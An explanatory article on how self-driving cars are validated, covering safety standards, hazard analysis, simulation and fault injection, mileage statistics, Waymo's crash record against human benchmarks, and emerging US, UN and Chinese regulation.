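A Cybercab that slows down for fog is safe only if its software recognises the fog, and Tesla needs to know whether it does before the car carries passengers. Test drives alone would take too long to answer such questions, so companies also use hazard analysis, simulation and closed-track trials. Some also explain in writing why the results justify removing the driver.

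### Broken parts, working parts and the written argument

ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011, covers parts that malfunction, such as a brake computer that freezes. Engineers score each hazard for how badly it could injure people (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for anyone to avoid that harm (1 to 3). A total of 10 puts the hazard in level D, the strictest class, and 9 puts it in level C.

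If the main brakes fail in city traffic, an alert driver might still stop the car with the parking brake, so engineers might score the hazard 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. A driverless taxi has nobody to do that, so the last score rises to 3 and the hazard moves to level D. At that level, the target for random hardware faults is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Engineers may split a level D requirement between two channels that each meet a lower level only if they can show the channels are sufficiently independent.

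ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. It attributes them to "functional insufficiencies", meaning either an incomplete specification or a component that does not perform well enough. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns such a weakness into dangerous behaviour, as low sun does for a camera. Waymo's school-bus fault belongs in this category because the car drove off even though its sensors and computers worked. Engineers using the standard try to make known dangers rarer by changing the design, and to find unknown ones by exploring new situations. The search for unknown dangers has no natural end because there is no complete list to check against.

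UL 4600 covers the safety case, a written argument that links each claim about the car to evidence. The American standards body UL first published the standard in 2020, and Koopman helped to write it. A company might claim that its car will not enter a closed lane at a dangerous speed, argue that the car detects cones from 150 metres and slows down when it is unsure, and cite test results for both. An assessor then looks for gaps, such as a case where a lorry hides the first ten cones. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for how safely a car must drive, so it can apply to any design, but a company can also write a long and orderly safety case around weak evidence.

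### Following one closed lane through the process

A hazard analysis starts by identifying the harm that could occur. For example, a road crew might close the right-hand lane of a motorway at night, with the closure missing from the car's map. The car could drive into the work area and hit somebody, or it could notice the cones late, brake hard and cause a rear-end collision. At 100 km/h, the car needs about 193 metres to stop comfortably and 55 metres under hard braking, so late detection is dangerous even if the car never enters the closed lane.

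Engineers next look for weaknesses that could lead to either outcome. For example, the map may be hours old, a distant cone may return fewer than five laser pulses, or the planner may find a path between two cones that passes every collision check. Then they look for circumstances that expose those weaknesses, known as triggering conditions, such as rain, a lorry ahead that hides the cones, or traffic alongside that prevents a lane change. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the testing-standards association ASAM, explains that the critical triggering conditions are the basis for both the design changes and the later tests.

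Six such variables with five values each give 15,625 combinations. A company can run all of them in simulation but only a few dozen on a track, so it would normally take the worst cases and some typical ones to the track.

It also needs an acceptance criterion, which is a limit on the remaining risk. Suppose the company decides that unmapped closures may cause no more than one injury in 100 million miles. If its cars meet such a closure every 1,000 miles, and one in 50 entries into a closed lane injures somebody, they may enter no more than one closed lane in 2,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the cars must pass about 6,000 closures without entering one, which takes 6 million miles. Testing for injuries directly would take 300 million miles without an injury. The first test is shorter only because the company assumes that one entry in 50 injures somebody, so the safety case needs good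 evidence for that figure.

This criterion may look strict, but a fleet that drives 500,000 miles a day and only just meets it would enter a closed lane nearly twice a week, which could be hard to defend in public. Waymo stopped its affected freeway service after 13 entries in April and May 2026, seven of them on one day.

After release, the company should count both the closures its cars meet and the ones they enter. It should also record how far away each car first detects the cones. If the safety case assumes 150 metres and one car in ten detects them only at 60, the assumption is wrong, even if no car has entered a closed lane yet. The company should also check for clusters of entries. If entries were independent and averaged one every four days, seven or more in a day would happen about once in 100 million days. The seven entries on one day in May therefore almost certainly had a shared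 cause, and the company should look for it without waiting for the average to rise.

### Creating conflicts on purpose

In fault injection, engineers corrupt the data that reaches the software and record what happens. The simplest version removes a sensor. Zhang and colleagues used this method to show that seven detectors depended almost entirely on lidar, which tests on clean data would not have revealed. But a car can easily detect a dead sensor, so removing one does little to test how the car handles a lidar partly blocked by dirt.

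Delaying a sensor's readings tests whether the software accounts for when each reading was taken. If it does not, a delay of 100 milliseconds causes a distance error of 2 metres at a closing speed of 20 metres a second, but only 10 centimetres at 1 metre a second. A delay test in a car park could therefore miss a fault that matters on a motorway.

Misalignment tests can show when a system performs better without a sensor, as it did without the cameras in Essl and colleagues' most severe test. A company could use such results to decide how far a camera may shift before the car ignores it. However, both studies graded lists of objects in recorded scenes, so neither shows whether a car would have crashed. Engineers have to run the planning software as well to find that out.

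Testers can also directly test how the car handles a conflict between sensors, for example by adding a pedestrian to the lidar data but not to the camera images. If the pedestrian is in the car's path, the right response is usually to slow down. A real pedestrian would block lidar pulses that otherwise hit the road behind, so the echoes from those pulses have to be removed from the data. If they remain, the network may react to a physically impossible scene instead of to the conflict. The test can't show how often such conflicts occur in traffic.

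An engineer can easily make a map out of date by deleting a closure or moving a lane line. But these artificial edits may be a poor substitute for real changes. A network that Du and colleagues trained on edited maps did little better than guessing on real changes.

Replaying recorded drives gives the software real sensor data, including dirt and glare, and a company can run a new release through millions of miles of recordings overnight. But the recording does not change when the software acts differently from the recorded car. If the new software brakes at 2 metres per second squared where the recorded car held its speed, after two seconds the car should be 4 metres behind its recorded position, and the images no longer match. The recorded driver behind will not slow down either.

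That limitation hardly matters for a car that has already stopped. A recording made beside a school bus stays accurate until the new software decides to move, and deciding to move while the bus's lights are still flashing is the fault. Replaying old school-bus stops through each new release is therefore an easy way to look for the error behind Waymo's recall. Koopman has asked how the school-bus failures, if they were new, got through Waymo's validation process.

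A sensor simulator calculates what the cameras, lidar and radar would record in an invented scene, and updates it as the car moves. It can place a simulated child in front of the car a million times without endangering anyone. But it models fog with equations, and if those equations leave out some of the ways real fog scatters laser pulses, a car can pass every simulated test and fail on the road. Engineers can check for this by rebuilding a real drive in the simulator and running the car's object detector on both versions. If the detector finds 99% of the simulated cones but only 90% of the real ones, the simulation is too easy.

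In simulation, the choice of scenes matters as much as the physics. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are impressive, but the scenes contain only mistakes that people make, so they would not include Waymo's school-bus fault.

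On a closed track, the sensors, tyres and rain are real, and testers can move a foam dummy out from behind a real van. But it is hard to repeat a test enough times to show that failures are rare. Thirty runs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the car fails less than about 10% of the time. Tracks are probably most useful for checking whether a simulator predicted the car's behaviour correctly.

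### Making rare events common in simulation

Most simulated driving is as uneventful as most real driving, so simulating it faithfully wastes a lot of computing. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common than they are in real life, then corrects for this by giving each one less weight:

crash rate = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

N is the number of runs, and cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. p(xᵢ) is how likely that run's situation is on real roads, and q(xᵢ) is how likely the engineers set it to be in simulation.

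Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in every 10,000 times a car passes, and the car hits the pedestrian in 2% of those cases. The true rate is then two collisions per million passes. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million passes to produce 100 collisions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. If the pedestrian instead steps out in half the runs, 10,000 runs produce 100 collisions. Weighting each collision by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, corrects for the pedestrian stepping out more often, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, again two per million. This estimate is about as precise but takes one five-thousandth as many runs. Engineers at the University of Michigan reported in 2023 that a more elaborate method, which trains the simulated traffic to challenge the car, speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

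The estimate depends on p being accurate. If pedestrians step out three times as often as the engineers assumed, the true rate is three times the estimate. An unexpected crash in a run without a pedestrian has a weight of about 2, so a single one would raise the estimate from 2 per million to about 200 per million. That could mean that the car has a serious fault or that one unlucky run has distorted the result, and engineers need more runs without a pedestrian to find out. The estimate leaves out any situation that nobody put into the simulator.

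### How many miles would be enough?

Real driving avoids these assumptions, but deaths are rare even among human drivers. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its rate was lower. If R is the probability of completing one mile without a death and C is the confidence required, the number of miles is:

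n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C at 95%, ln(1 − C) is ln(0.05), or about −3.0. R is 1 − 0.0000000109, so ln(R) is almost exactly −0.0000000109. Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the average driver's, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without being involved in a fatal crash, whoever is at fault. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so it has almost certainly passed that distance. But in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person died. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. A fleet exactly as dangerous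 as the average driver would be expected to have about three deaths in 271 million miles, but would have about a one-in-five chance of having no more than one. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock use this formula, in which λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the fleet's lower one:

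n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

A test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement would need more than 11 billion miles of driving to show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers. Driving that far would take 100 cars about 500 years.

"Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". That still holds before release, which is why Mobileye wanted to test two channels separately. But the conclusion looks too pessimistic for a large fleet that is much safer than human drivers. Two or fewer deaths in 580 million miles would be enough to show that a fleet was safer, and a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human rate would have an 87% chance of that result. Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027 at its early 2026 pace of roughly 17 million miles a month, though its cars will by then be running different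 software from what they used for most of those miles.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a comparison of injury rates can reach a firm result much sooner. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper from Waymo by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, compares 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving across 11 types of crash. Waymo has since extended the same method to 271.3 million miles.

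| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell most, from an expected 404 to 15. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, to 88, and now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. They include crashes where another driver runs into the back of a Waymo, which its software can do less to prevent, but unnecessary braking by the Waymo could also cause rear-end crashes.

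The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

A stronger objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that the car drives as well as a careful person. Crash rates also vary with the time of day, and Waymo lacks the mileage data to correct for this. The age of human drivers' cars seems to matter less. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than drivers in general and 86% fewer than drivers of recent models. Trips with nobody in the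 car may help explain the lower injury rate, but they cannot explain the similar reduction in crashes that set off an airbag.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has independently checked Waymo's crash record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not crashes on public roads. They then judged which of the remaining crashes a person would normally report to the police, which left 64.

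That is 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Allowing for chance variation in a count of 64, the true figure is between about 59% and 75%. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes alone, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The results for individual cities vary more. Waymo had 35% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

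IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive. Consumer Reports (2026), the American product-testing organisation, has asked NHTSA to make companies report their mileage and whether a car was using remote assistance or had started a fallback when it crashed.

### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

Waymo knew of no collisions when it filed its school-bus recall, so those violations had not affected its crash rate. An average can also hide failures that do injure people. Suppose a fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in ordinary traffic, but 20 times as many in a situation that accounts for 0.1% of human injury crashes. Its overall reduction would still be 80%, and that figure would not reveal the problem, even if children faced most of the extra risk.

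Averages also combine software releases. As Waymo says, splitting its miles by release would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions. But the August 2025 release changed how its cars behaved around school buses within weeks, and a good record over millions of miles on older software could not have predicted that. Koopman argues that if the failures were new, they undermine claims of safety based on accumulated miles. He also roughly estimated that Waymo's cars might be 10 times worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. The public data is not enough to check either this estimate or Waymo's own claim that its cars do better than people.

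Neither argument invalidates the crash record. Two separate analyses support a large reduction in injury crashes, of about 80%, which indicates that replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars has reduced injuries so far. Judging whether the current software release stops for a school bus requires a different measure, the number of failures per encounter, counted separately for each kind of cue and each release.

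### What regulators require

In the United States, manufacturers do not need federal approval before releasing a car. They certify that it meets existing vehicle standards, and NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Those standards do not yet include tests of how an automated driving system handles conflicting cues, and they do not require a second sensing channel or a safety case. Koopman wants federal tests for school buses, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. He writes that these tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and make recalls easier to justify, though passing them would not prove that a car was safe.

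Some of this may change. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called in July 2026 for mandatory safety management systems, which are a company's procedures for finding and controlling risks. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026) reported that a transport bill passed by a House committee in the spring would require a safety case for automated lorries. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, has told developers that cars obstructing emergency crews are "not acceptable", according to Transport Topics (2026), but so far the agency has planned meetings about this rather than a rule.

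NHTSA has proposed amending its standards on windscreen wiping and defrosting for automated cars without manual controls, which makes sense if nobody needs to look through the windscreen. But the cameras still need a clear view, and no federal standard requires a company to keep them clean.

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first global regulations for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One is a global technical regulation under an agreement that includes the United States, and each country decides how much of it to put into its own law. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it will take effect after a six-month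 period that began on 30 July, unless more than a fifth of the member countries object.

Both resemble UL 4600 more than a driving test. A manufacturer must submit a safety case, pass an audit of its safety management, and report serious incidents after release. It must also show that its simulations and other tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. If a system relies on a person to take over and that person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains.

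Automated driving systems must be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is higher than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark but harder to measure. The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no numerical performance requirements. Consumer Reports argues that comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria, and that a safety case could become just paperwork without independent review.

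China has gone further on outside testing. Its first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, regulators will review the company's safety procedures and audit its safety documents, and a third party will test the system in simulation, on a track and on the road. The car must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre when the system can no longer drive. According to Ian's (2026) *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*, the June draft also barred Level 4 cars from depending on remote assistance to do the driving. Waymo's remote agents advise the car but don't drive it, so its arrangement would probably satisfy that rule.

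The same article rebutted a widely shared claim that China would require lidar at Level 4. The Chinese draft named no sensors, and the UN draft required no particular technology. A camera-only car can therefore qualify under both sets of rules, but its maker has to show that the car stays safe when glare or fog blinds every camera at once.
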